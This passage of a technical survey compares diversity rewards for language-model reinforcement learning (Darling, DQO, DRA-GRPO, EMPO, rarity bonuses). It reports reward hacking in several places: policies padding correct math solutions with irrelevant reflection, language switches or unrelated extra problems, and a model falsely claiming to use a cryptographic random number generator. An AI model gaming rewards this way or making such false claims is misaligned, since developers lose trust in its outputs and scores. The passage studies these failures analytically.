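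In the printed examples, the Darling version's answers are more varied but have flaws that the scores don't capture. One user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and adds that no reasoning is needed. The original 70B model gives "Amazon" four times. The Darling version gives Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of justification despite the user's instruction. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the original model always gives 53. The Darling version gives 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four answers include the claim that it used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model that only writes text doesn't have.

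Li and colleagues see the varied explanations as a strength, since even a repeated suggestion comes with a new rationale. But if the classifier treats "53" with two different explanations as two different answers, the policy can raise its diversity score, and so its reward, by keeping the number and changing only the explanation. This is only a suspicion, because nobody has measured how often the classifier makes that mistake.

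### Results in mathematics

The NoveltyBench annotations don't cover mathematics, so Li and colleagues built a second classifier. Eight models wrote solutions, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct labelled pairs of them as equivalent or different, and a smaller model learned to predict the labels. It matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 test pairs, which is only weak evidence that it would agree with people. Under the labelling instructions, two solutions that share an approach still count as different if they differ in important intermediate steps. This is a looser standard than Lee and colleagues used when they counted approaches.

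The policies were Qwen3 4B Base and Qwen3 14B Base, trained on 10,000 problems with no KL penalty. Quality was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so the diversity score affected only correct solutions. The table shows pass@1 and pass@128, estimated from 256 samples per problem and averaged over four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 14.3% | 50.2% |
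| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 19.3% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Darling | 36.1% | 70.2% |

For the 14B model, the paper's main text gives Darling's advantage in pass@1 as 1.90 percentage points. The results for the four sets in an appendix show an average advantage of 3.90 points, so 1.90 is probably a misprint.

The largest gains came on HMMT, the hardest of the four sets, where the 14B model's pass@128 was 34.4% with GRPO and 50.4% with Darling. But HMMT has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about five problems. Two of the other sets are equally small, so OlympiadBench, with 675 problems, provides firmer evidence. Both models' pass@128 on OlympiadBench fell slightly after GRPO training. For the 14B model, it was 73.8% before training, 71.6% with GRPO and 76.4% with Darling. Darling's pass@1 was also 5.8 points higher than GRPO's.

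Darling's benefit sometimes appears only after many attempts. On AIME 2025, the 14B models trained with GRPO and Darling did about equally well up to eight attempts, and both had a pass@8 of 43.0%. At 128 attempts, Darling reached 71.3% and GRPO 60.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the better pass@1 to exploration, since a policy that keeps trying different solutions during training finds more that work. The results fit this explanation but aren't a direct test of it. They also make it unlikely that the policy earned its diversity reward mainly through superficial changes, which would not have solved more problems.

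### How the policy gamed word sequences

A classifier is harder to build than a count of word sequences, so Li and colleagues tested whether a count would be enough. They replaced D with the fraction of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. An answer scores 1 if it shares no sequences with the others and 0 if all its sequences are shared.

On open-ended requests, this reward led to about the same quality as the classifier. The policy trained with it won 53.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with Darling's 55.2%, and 71.9% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, compared with Darling's 68.8%. But it gave only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt, while Darling gave 5.49. Rewarding new word sequences led the policy to produce some new ideas, but far fewer than using the classifier did.

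Li and colleagues read the policy's solutions to math problems and found that it gamed the reward, often by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

Their printed example is a geometry problem about distances from the walls of a room. The solution reaches its final answer, 8, then continues with four more sections that don't help solve the problem. The first covers the hard parts, such as how to assign the coordinates, and contains the remark "If I had to do it over, I'd probably number the walls or something." The second describes lessons learned and claims readiness for similar problems in the AMC 8, a school competition. The third suggests extending the problem to four dimensions, and the fourth rates the difficulty as somewhere between easy and hard.

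Adding chatty reflection can raise the reward because correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text. A plain solution might contain 200 four-word sequences, of which 60 occur in no other solution, giving it a score of 60/200, or 0.30. If the policy adds another 200 sequences of reflection that no other solution contains, the score rises to 260/400, or 0.65. The checker looks only at the final answer, so the reward more than doubles while the mathematics stays the same. Switching languages works in a similar way, because a sentence in another language shares almost no word sequences with the English solutions.

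| Reward for Qwen3 4B Base | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 23.40% | 53.42% |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.49% | 54.46% |
| Correctness × classifier diversity (Darling) | 26.91% | 61.04% |

This is an observed case of gaming, with an example and a plausible mechanism, but Li and colleagues don't count how many solutions contained such padding. The scores also don't show how much damage it did. Pass@1 was only 0.9 points lower than under GRPO, which could be chance because the three test sets are small, and it was higher on one of them. The missed improvement is a clearer loss, since Darling gained 3.5 points over GRPO when trained on the same problems.

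Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they rewarded low word overlap. Their policy varied the text but used fewer approaches. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports a more severe case. Rewarding diversity in wrong solutions, or in all solutions, led the policy to write ever longer texts for a higher bonus, and its test results dropped sharply. Rewarding diversity only in correct solutions limited this problem.

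Multiplying by a correctness score of 1 or 0 prevents a policy from earning the diversity bonus with wrong answers, but the policy can still add irrelevant text to correct ones. The policy trained with four-word sequences as its diversity measure padded its solutions in this way, so the measure itself has to ignore such additions. Judging by pass@1 and pass@128, Darling's classifier seems to have been harder to exploit like this, although no experiment tested it by inserting irrelevant text.

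### How much the diversity reward contributes

Darling differs from the GRPO baseline in two ways. It multiplies quality by semantic difference, and Li and colleagues also removed a step from the training method. The main results measure the combined effect of both changes.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives every group about the same influence on the policy, so noise in the scores can affect training about as much as real differences in quality. For example, if four equally good jokes get scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers that do differ in quality, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, get similar advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26.

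The next table shows the two changes separately for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval win rate, then the number of distinct answers.

| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7%, 2.08 | 52.6%, 2.28 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 48.5%, 2.79 | 53.8%, 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier diversity | 51.6%, 3.35 | 55.2%, 5.49 |

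The two changes increase diversity much more together than separately. Removing the division alone adds 0.20 distinct answers and the classifier reward alone adds 1.27, but together they add 3.41. With the division kept, the classifier reward recovers less than half of the diversity that GRPO lost. The noise argument explains why removing the division helps in general, but not why it helps the classifier reward so much more than the other rewards.

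Most of Darling's quality gain over GRPO comes from removing the division. Darling beats GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, and removing the division without rewarding diversity accounts for 3.8 of them. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, Darling wins 68.8% of comparisons and standard GRPO 61.1%, but GRPO without the division already wins 68.1%. The claim that rewarding diversity also improves open-ended answers therefore rests on much smaller differences than the main comparison suggests. The published ablations cover only the 8B model, so the gains at 70B may also come mostly from removing the division.

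The mathematical results don't have this weakness. With rewards of 1 or 0, GRPO scored 23.5% on pass@1 without the division and 23.4% with it, and pass@128 hardly changed either. Darling's improvement must therefore come from something else, most likely the diversity reward.

The choice between adding and multiplying mattered less than the invented example suggests. In a test with the 8B model, Li and colleagues rescaled quality and diversity to each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then added them.

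| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + diversity | 53.2% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

Multiplying did slightly better on AlpacaEval and about the same elsewhere. It also saves developers from having to rescale the two scores or choose a weight, which is how Li and colleagues justify it.

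Rescaling doesn't remove the danger of rewarding nonsense. Rescaling both columns within the rainy-afternoon group and adding them gives the answers scores of 0.15, 0.00, −0.16 and 0.01, in the order of the table. The random string, at 0.01, beats two sensible answers. An instruction-tuned model rarely writes random strings, which may be why the additive run went well. The danger would be greater in long training runs or with a policy that already produces some incoherent text, but the experiment tested neither.

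### Training and testing on the same annotations

Darling scores the diversity of answers to open-ended requests with a classifier trained on 1,000 annotated pairs of answers. The classifier that NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers was trained on annotations from the same collection, and Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from answers to the benchmark's own prompts. The two classifiers are different networks and won't make all the same mistakes, but both are likely to be wrong in the same direction where the annotations are sparse or misleading. A policy that learned to exploit such an error in training would also look diverse on NoveltyBench.

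This matters most for the claim that Darling fully preserves diversity. At 8B, Darling leads the original model by only 0.21 distinct answers, which a few repeated answers with new explanations, like the two versions of "53", could account for. Its lead of 3.41 over GRPO is much too large for a few such repeats to explain.

The other open-ended tests don't settle the matter. EQ-Bench uses a judge with no connection to NoveltyBench, and Darling did best there on originality and avoiding clichés, but these criteria apply to single texts, not to variation across a set. The measure based on four-word sequences doesn't account for meaning. The mathematical results are more independent, because a program decides whether a solution is correct, but they involve a different classifier and a different kind of diversity.

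*Creative Priming* provides an outside comparison, though it proposes a rival method. It drew 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt and counted those that were good, different in meaning from each other and unlike a set of reference answers. Its own method, which trains a second model to write a short hint for a frozen one, produced 22.8 such answers. The two baselines trained directly for quality and diversity, one of which was Darling, produced 16.4 and 7.6. The count puts Darling at a disadvantage because it requires answers to differ from the reference set, whereas Darling's reward compares answers only with each other.

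A fairer test would have people sort a sample of Darling's answers into groups without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether the classifier still agrees with people after a policy has been trained against it. The original annotation covered only 1,100 pairs, so even a new set of that size would be practical to collect.

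## Rewarding the volume that answers span in embedding space

Darling's classifier only labels two answers as equivalent or different, so it doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. DDPO and CrPO measure this with the average distance between the answers' embeddings, but that average can be high even when a group contains only two ideas. Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), introduced in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), therefore rewards the volume that a group of answers spans in embedding space.

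### Average distance and volume

Suppose every answer's vector has length 1. The matrix L holds the inner product of each pair, so the entry in row i and column j is vᵢ · vⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The *determinant* of L is a single number that equals the squared volume of the slanted box with these vectors as its edges. For two vectors, the box is a parallelogram and

det L = 1 − (v₁ · v₂)²

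This is 1 if the vectors are at right angles and 0 if they coincide.

Three unit vectors at right angles to each other have a mean cosine distance of 1 and span a cube, so the determinant is also 1. If two of them coincide while the third stays at a right angle, the three distances are 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is 2/3. But the determinant falls to 0 because the vectors now lie in a plane.

Average distance can be high even when most answers are copies. If five of ten answers repeat one idea and the other five repeat another, 25 of the 45 pairs still contain different ideas. Moving the two ideas further apart raises the average distance but leaves the volume at zero, because the ten vectors span only two dimensions.

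The idea comes from *determinantal point processes* (DPPs), probability models for choosing a subset of a collection. A DPP chooses each subset with probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix, so it rarely picks similar items together.

### Combining volume with quality

DQO samples k answers to a prompt and maximises the average of

Σᵢ r(yᵢ) + α · log det L − β · (KL divergence)

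where r is the quality score and α sets the weight of diversity. If α equals β, the ideal distribution over groups has a simple geometric form. Each answer's vector is stretched by a factor that grows with its quality and its probability under the reference model, and each group's probability is proportional to the squared volume of the stretched vectors. A large volume needs long vectors that point in different directions, which means good answers that differ.

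A language model can only approximate this ideal, because it draws each answer independently. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers with vectors at right angles. A DPP that picks two answers always picks both, but a policy that samples twice draws the same answer twice at least half the time, however it divides its probability between them.

Repeated answers also make the determinant 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. DQO therefore uses log det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table shows the effect for four answers.

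| Arrangement of four answers | Mean cosine distance | det L | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two pairs at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Two pairs in opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 | 1.61 |
| All at right angles | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

Mean distance ranks the two opposite pairs highest. The adjusted volume scores them the same as four copies of one answer, because opposite vectors lie on the same line. The adjusted volume also gives partial credit for two distinct ideas, which the plain determinant does not.

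### Paying each answer for what it adds

A group has only one volume. If every answer receives the same diversity score, a copy earns as much as the answer that made the group diverse, and the policy gets a noisy signal about what to change. DQO instead pays each answer its *marginal contribution*, which compares the group's volume with and without it:

diversity credit for answer i = α · log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

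Here L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i. Subtracting the other answers' score doesn't change the average update, because that score doesn't depend on answer i, but it reduces the noise.

Suppose a group has two identical suggestions to bake bread and one suggestion to play a board game, whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. The determinant of L + I is 6. Removing the board game answer lowers it to 3, so that answer earns log(6/3) = 0.69. Removing one of the bread answers lowers it to 4, so each bread answer earns log(6/4) = 0.41.

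Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, before weighting by α, the credit lies between 0 and log(1 + k). For vectors of length 1, the limits are tighter, at log(1 + 1/k) and log 2. With their default settings of k = 4 and α = 1, an answer that resembles no other therefore earns at most 0.47 more than a copy. They divide the quality scores by an observed maximum to bring them to a similar scale, so a random string can't outscore a sensible answer whose scaled quality is more than 0.47 higher.

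This protection depends on how much of the identity matrix DQO adds. With 0.1 · I in place of I, the largest possible advantage rises from 0.47 to 2.12, enough to outweigh most differences in quality. In experiments on the Dolly instruction dataset, this change raised distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.96 but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten answers scored lower, at 6.38 instead of 8.74. With 0.5 · I, diversity rose and quality did not fall.

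### Results

In a first test, the researchers asked for a city to visit and a reason, and sampled 100 recommendations from each trained model.

| Training reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and volume (DQO) | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

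With mean distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations, as expected from the argument about clusters. Volume spread the recommendations more widely, but the top three cities still made up 86%. The effective number of cities (the exponential of the entropy) is 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 for the three rewards. These results come from one prompt, so they illustrate the difference between the rewards but don't measure it reliably.

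The main experiments covered school mathematics (GSM8K), news summaries, short stories built from keywords, and Dolly. The policies were small models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B for mathematics and Llama 3.2 1B for the rest. The quality-only baseline used GRPO for mathematics and PPO for the other tasks. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Two other baselines rewarded improbable answers (GRPO-likelihood) or random token choices (GRPO-entropy).

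| Method | Dolly, distinct-4 | Dolly, best score of ten | GSM8K, distinct-4 | GSM8K, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.64 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| GRPO-likelihood | 0.70 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| GRPO-entropy | 0.75 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

Only DQO improved on the quality-only baseline in every column without a large loss elsewhere. However, GRPO-likelihood nearly matched it on Dolly, and GRPO-entropy had a slightly higher pass@10 on GSM8K. A larger diversity weight α might have put DQO ahead on GSM8K, since setting α to 5 raised its pass@10 to 93.3% and its pass@1 from 76.3% to 77.7%. But on Dolly, doubling α to 2 lowered the average quality of a single answer.

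The claim that DQO also improves single answers is uncertain. The paper reports an average score on Dolly of 5.92 for DQO and 5.65 for PPO, but elsewhere it gives 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO model. The two DQO scores differ by more than twice the reported improvement over PPO.

Most of the diversity measures count words, so they are independent of the embeddings used in training but don't capture meaning. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini to judge diversity, and it rated DQO more diverse on all four tasks. On 18 prompts that people also judged, DQO's average preference score was 0.66 from people and 0.67 from GPT-4o-mini, where 0.5 means no difference. The researchers call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation in the published numbers is only about 0.4. GPT-4o-mini's ratings therefore seem to match people's on which model is more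 diverse overall, but not reliably on individual prompts.

### New problems after the correct answer

When the reward for GSM8K was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the policy gamed the diversity term by solving the problem and then adding unrelated text. In the printed example, it correctly works out that someone has 110 coins, then starts a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

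The added text raises the volume because the embedding represents the whole answer. Two correct solutions with a cosine similarity of 0.95 give a determinant of about 0.10. If each answer then goes on to a different problem and the similarity falls to 0.5, the determinant rises to 0.75, although neither solution has changed.

To reduce the reward for unrelated text, the researchers first multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the prompt. The policy exploited this too, by adding text that resembled the prompt. For example, after solving a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it wrote and solved another about walking Bobby's dog.

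Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues finally replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scores the entire answer, and report that the gaming stopped. All the main GSM8K results use this reward model. They list as a limitation that this gives up the main advantage of mathematics, a reward that a program can check exactly. They don't report how often the policy padded its answers under any of the three rewards.

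This observed gaming closely resembles the padding that Li and colleagues saw with four-word sequences, so replacing word counts with embeddings doesn't prevent this kind of gaming. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* caps the diversity reward for each answer as a precaution. With a cap, padding can still raise the reward, but only until the reward reaches the cap.

### Counting only valid answers

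*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards marginal contributions, but excludes invalid answers before measuring diversity. Its policy rewrites worked mathematics solutions so that another model can learn from them without losing its general abilities. The policy writes ten versions for each problem. A program checks the final answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then checks the reasoning. Only versions that pass both checks can earn a reward for diversity or for being probable under the original model.

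A valid version's diversity credit is the mean pairwise distance among all valid versions minus the mean with that version removed, with negative results set to zero. An invalid version therefore earns no credit and can't raise the credit of a valid one. A correct solution with an unrelated problem added could also fail the reasoning check, though nobody tested this.

Wang and colleagues' reward uses each valid version's contribution to an average, whereas DQO uses each answer's contribution to a volume. With three or more valid versions, the contributions to the average sum to zero before the negative ones are removed. If three versions are all at right angles, removing any one leaves the average unchanged, so none of them receives a reward. Under DQO, each would receive log 2. Wang and colleagues' reward thus favours versions that are more unusual than the rest of the group, while DQO also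 rewards answers when every one adds a new direction. The difference matters less than it seems, because GRPO ignores any amount that all the answers in a group receive.

In an ablation with Llama 3.2 3B, Wang and colleagues gave the extra rewards to invalid rewrites too. The share of valid rewrites fell from 75.0% to 71.6%, and the average mathematics score of the model trained on them fell from 21.1 to 19.5. This supports withholding the extra rewards from invalid rewrites, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity reward, because the change also affected the reward for probable text. Removing only the diversity reward lowered the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.2. The validity check may be imperfect, since the researchers haven't compared DeepSeek's judgements of reasoning with people's.

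### Dividing the reward by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, give each answer its own adjustment without calculating a volume:

adjusted reward = quality / (1 + sum of its cosine similarities to the other answers)

In a group of six, an answer whose embedding is at right angles to all the others keeps its full reward, while each of six identical answers keeps a sixth of its reward. As with Darling, wrong answers earn nothing, but the policy can still pad correct ones.

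The sum of an answer's similarities to the others contains the same information as its average distance from them, so it doesn't depend on whether the others are copies of each other. An answer at right angles to five others keeps its full reward whether the five express one idea or five. The copies do lose some of their own reward, so training still encourages the policy to vary them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 problems and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Adding the adjustment to GRPO raised average pass@1 from 54.8% to 56.7%. Nearly all of this gain comes from two small sets, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, where the model answered three more problems correctly in total. On the three larger sets, scores rose by 0.2 points or not at all. The adjustment also raised the average for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't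 divide by the group's standard deviation, from 56.0% to 58.2%, with gains of nearly two points on each of two larger sets. The main comparison covers only single attempts, so it doesn't show whether the solutions became more varied.

### Whether incoherent text gains volume

An embedding model returns a vector for any string, even nonsense. If it places all nonsense in one region, the first random string in a group adds a lot of volume and later ones add little. If it scatters random strings in many directions, each one can earn close to the maximum credit, and only the quality score discourages the policy from generating them.

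None of these studies reports embedding random or malformed text and measuring the volume it adds. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which rewards distance from the nearest other answer, warns that irrelevant or malformed answers could exploit a reward for diversity alone, but it gives this as a reason for its safeguards, not as an observed result.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that volume can favour wrong answers. It uses a DPP to choose ten answers from a larger pool, without any training. Ordinary samples of GSM8K solutions were correct 68% of the time. When the method chose almost entirely by volume, only 50% were correct, while the chance that at least one of the ten was right barely changed (91.5% compared with 92.5%). In a related test, the selection contained hardly any more pairs that reached the same answer by different derivations.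 It did contain more pairs with different final answers, and when a problem has only one right answer, at least one answer in each such pair is wrong.

The same paper compared how far a solution's embedding moves when its final answer changes and when only its list markers, connecting words and spacing change. With MiniLM-L6, apparently DQO's default embedding model, changing the answer moved the embedding farther in only 0.2% of comparisons, and with a larger embedding model it did so in 5%. A policy rewarded for volume could therefore gain more from superficial rewording than from a mathematically important change.

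The selection experiment on open-ended text found no sign that volume favours gibberish. When the method chose ten texts from 400 almost entirely by volume, their average log-probability was −60, compared with −82 for ordinary samples at the same temperature. But the chosen texts may have been shorter, which would also raise their probability. As with a fixed pool of preference pairs, the result is weak evidence about what a policy might learn to write during training.

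The closest result from training is the collapse in quality when DQO used 0.1 · I. It shows that training will trade quality for volume if the reward for volume is strong enough. The paper includes no answers from that run, so we can't tell whether they were incoherent, off-topic or just poor.

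## Semantic entropy and rarity as rewards in mathematical reasoning

Most mathematics problems have a single correct final answer, so a program can group sampled solutions by final answer instead of comparing embeddings. Computing semantic entropy this way takes little compute during training. One method rewards a policy for low semantic entropy, and another uses it only to decide how much the policy learns from each problem. Other methods raise entropy by rewarding solutions that are rare among the samples.

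### Eight solutions in three clusters

Suppose a policy solves a problem eight times and its final answers form clusters of 5, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the cluster shares, is

−(0.625 · ln 0.625 + 0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.125 · ln 0.125) ≈ 0.90

To reward agreement, each solution can receive a reward equal to the fraction of solutions in its cluster, while a reward for rarity can use the negative logarithm of that fraction.

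| Cluster | Reward for agreement | Reward for rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Five solutions | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| Two solutions | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| One solution | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The rarity reward, averaged over the eight solutions, equals the entropy. The lone solution gets the highest rarity reward even if it is nonsense, and the five matching solutions get the highest agreement reward even if they are all wrong.

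Multiplying the rarity reward by a correctness score of 1 or 0 ensures that nonsense earns nothing. But if solutions are clustered by final answer, all the correct ones fall into the same cluster and earn the same reward, so the reward no longer encourages variety among them. Developers who want that variety have to cluster by something else, such as the method used. If five of eight solutions use one valid method, two use another and one is nonsense, the rewards per solution are 0.47, 1.39 and 0 respectively.

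The logarithm is still a problem when all eight solutions are correct and use the same method, because their share is then 1 and they earn 0, the same as a wrong solution. The rarity rewards below use formulas that avoid this problem.

### Rewarding agreement

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), which trains a policy on mathematics problems without using their correct answers. The policy writes seven solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward is the share of the group that reached the same final answer. GRPO's formula then turns the rewards into advantages. In the example of eight solutions, only the most common answer has a reward above the average of 0.47, so it becomes more likely and the other two become less likely.

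EMPO relies on the observation that answers a model gives consistently are more often right. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B on five sets of mathematics problems from 30.7% to 48.1%. GRPO, which unlike EMPO used the correct answers, reached 46.8%.

Some of EMPO's gains may come from learning the expected answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5 3B Base scored 6.8% before EMPO training and 34.1% after. Showing the model five worked examples instead of training it raised its score to 35.3%. Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that EMPO training didn't converge.

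A policy can maximise EMPO's reward by always giving the same answer, even if it is wrong. To keep training from collapsing onto frequent wrong answers, Zhang, Wu and colleagues train only on problems whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold excludes problems where the answers are so scattered that even the most common one is unreliable. The lower threshold excludes problems where the samples already agree, because further training could make the policy overconfident and its outputs less varied.

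Entropy depends only on cluster sizes, so the thresholds can't show whether the majority answer is right. If the five solutions in the example share a wrong answer and the two share the right one, the entropy is still 0.90 and EMPO reinforces the wrong answer. With a lower threshold of 0.4, training on this problem would stop only when seven of the eight samples gave the wrong answer, at an entropy of 0.38.

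The researchers did observe gaming on questions with free-form answers, where they needed a model to decide which answers meant the same thing. They first used DeBERTa, which has about 300 million parameters, but its clusters were poor, and they report "frequent reward hacking". EMPO worked on these questions after they switched to a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

The EMPO paper doesn't describe the answers the policy used to game the reward. The policy may have learned to write vague answers that DeBERTa matched with almost anything. A policy trained with EMPO earns more reward when the clustering model wrongly merges different answers, whereas one trained with Darling earns more when the classifier wrongly separates equivalent ones.

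EMPO lowers entropy only over final answers, so two solutions that reach the same answer by different methods count as agreeing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes related methods that lower the entropy of individual tokens. One does this during generation, without changing the model's parameters.

### Learning less from uncertain problems

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, treat high semantic entropy as a sign that a problem is beyond the policy's current ability. Their method doesn't reward agreement or variety. It multiplies each advantage by a factor that shrinks as the entropy rises:

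adjusted advantage = advantage · f(α · semantic entropy / log m)

where m is the number of samples and log m is the highest possible entropy. The policy therefore learns less from problems on which its answers are scattered. The advantages themselves come from checking the final answers, as in ordinary GRPO.

SEED-GRPO estimates entropy by averaging the negative log probability over the clusters, without weighting them by size. If each cluster's probability is its share of the sampled answers, clusters of 5, 2 and 1 give 1.31, compared with 0.90 under the usual weighted formula, and clusters of 7 and 1 give 1.11, compared with 0.38. A single stray answer can therefore make the model look much less certain than it would under the usual formula.

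The paper reports that SEED-GRPO averaged 56.6% accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But the 56.6% came from the best run, and the average of three runs was 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The best run also trained for 928 steps, while Dr. GRPO trained for 400. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO solved 12 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one fewer than Dr. GRPO, and scored 81.4% on MATH, compared with 80.0% for Dr. GRPO.

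The default α of 0.02 also casts doubt on the explanation. The advantage is unchanged when the entropy is zero, and if the linear version of f is 1 minus its input, this α reduces the updates by at most 2%, which could hardly raise accuracy by several points. Longer training and variation between runs are more likely causes.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) points out that entropy-based methods such as EMPO and SEED-GRPO may overlook differences within clusters. So in mathematics, they can miss different ways of reaching the same answer, the kind of variety that most of the rarity rewards try to promote.

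### Rare proofs that pass a check

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied GRPO on proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. The trained model did better than the original with a few attempts per theorem but worse with hundreds.

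Rare proofs matter when a policy gets many attempts at each theorem. If a policy proves a theorem in one of 512 attempts on average, its pass@512 is 63%. Making the proof 20% more likely raises this to 70%. For a theorem that the policy proves half the time, the same relative increase leaves pass@512 at practically 100%.

To reinforce rare proofs, the researchers sorted the m samples for each theorem by their probability under the policy, with the most likely first, and used the reward

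reward = correctness · (1 − 0.25 · (m − rank)/m)

With 32 samples, the rarest correct proof earns 1, the most likely correct proof earns about 0.76, and every incorrect proof earns 0. Training skips groups whose proofs are all correct or all incorrect, so the policy never learns from rarity alone.

The policy was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open model for writing Lean proofs. Training went through 9,600 theorems once, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows how many theorems the model proved during training. *Passes* is the number of times training reused each batch of samples.

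| Training | Passes | KL coefficient | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| GRPO with rarity reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| GRPO with rarity reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best run used the rarity reward and proved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, but it also used two passes and a stronger KL penalty. It proved only 57 more than the run with those same two settings and no rarity reward. The reward's practical advantage is speed, since one pass with it did as well as two passes without it and the update took half as long.

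On 200 held-out theorems, the reward clearly improved results when the model had many attempts at each theorem and slightly worsened them when it had only one or two. A control run with only the stronger KL penalty no longer did worse than the original policy, but it didn't do substantially better.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the method reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems. The original policy scored 83.1%, and DeepSeek's own version trained with reinforcement learning scored 87.5%. On miniF2F, a standard test, DeepSeek's version scored slightly higher, 51.2% to 50.6%. The differences between the two trained versions are within or close to the margins of error.

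### Counting final answers

A policy that has never solved a problem gets no useful feedback from a reward for correct solutions. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, therefore also reward rare wrong answers. They noticed that a policy trained with GRPO eventually solved fewer of its training problems than the untrained model did with the same number of samples.

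This is surprising because GRPO makes no update from a problem whose samples are all wrong, apart from the KL penalty. The researchers concluded that when a policy becomes less varied on problems it has solved, this loss of variety spreads to problems it hasn't. On unsolved problems, the trained policy gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained one.

The untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, so a program can easily keep count. If the policy has given an answer N times to the same problem during training, the answer earns a bonus of

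bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, the bonus is 1 when N is 1, 0.5 when N is 4 and 0.1 when N is 100.

A policy could collect this bonus by ending any solution with a number it hasn't used before. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update, so training changes the reasoning but not the choice of answer. This is a precaution, and they don't report observing any such gaming. The protection is only partial, since careless reasoning that leads to a new wrong answer still earns the bonus.

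With the bonus, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Base solved more problems during training but didn't consistently do better on test problems. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers harmed what the policies learned. They got better test results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus raises an answer's reward until the policy has given that answer four times, and lowers it after that. If all the answers in a group are correct, they set the bonus to zero, because otherwise the policy would learn to avoid a correct answer it had given often.

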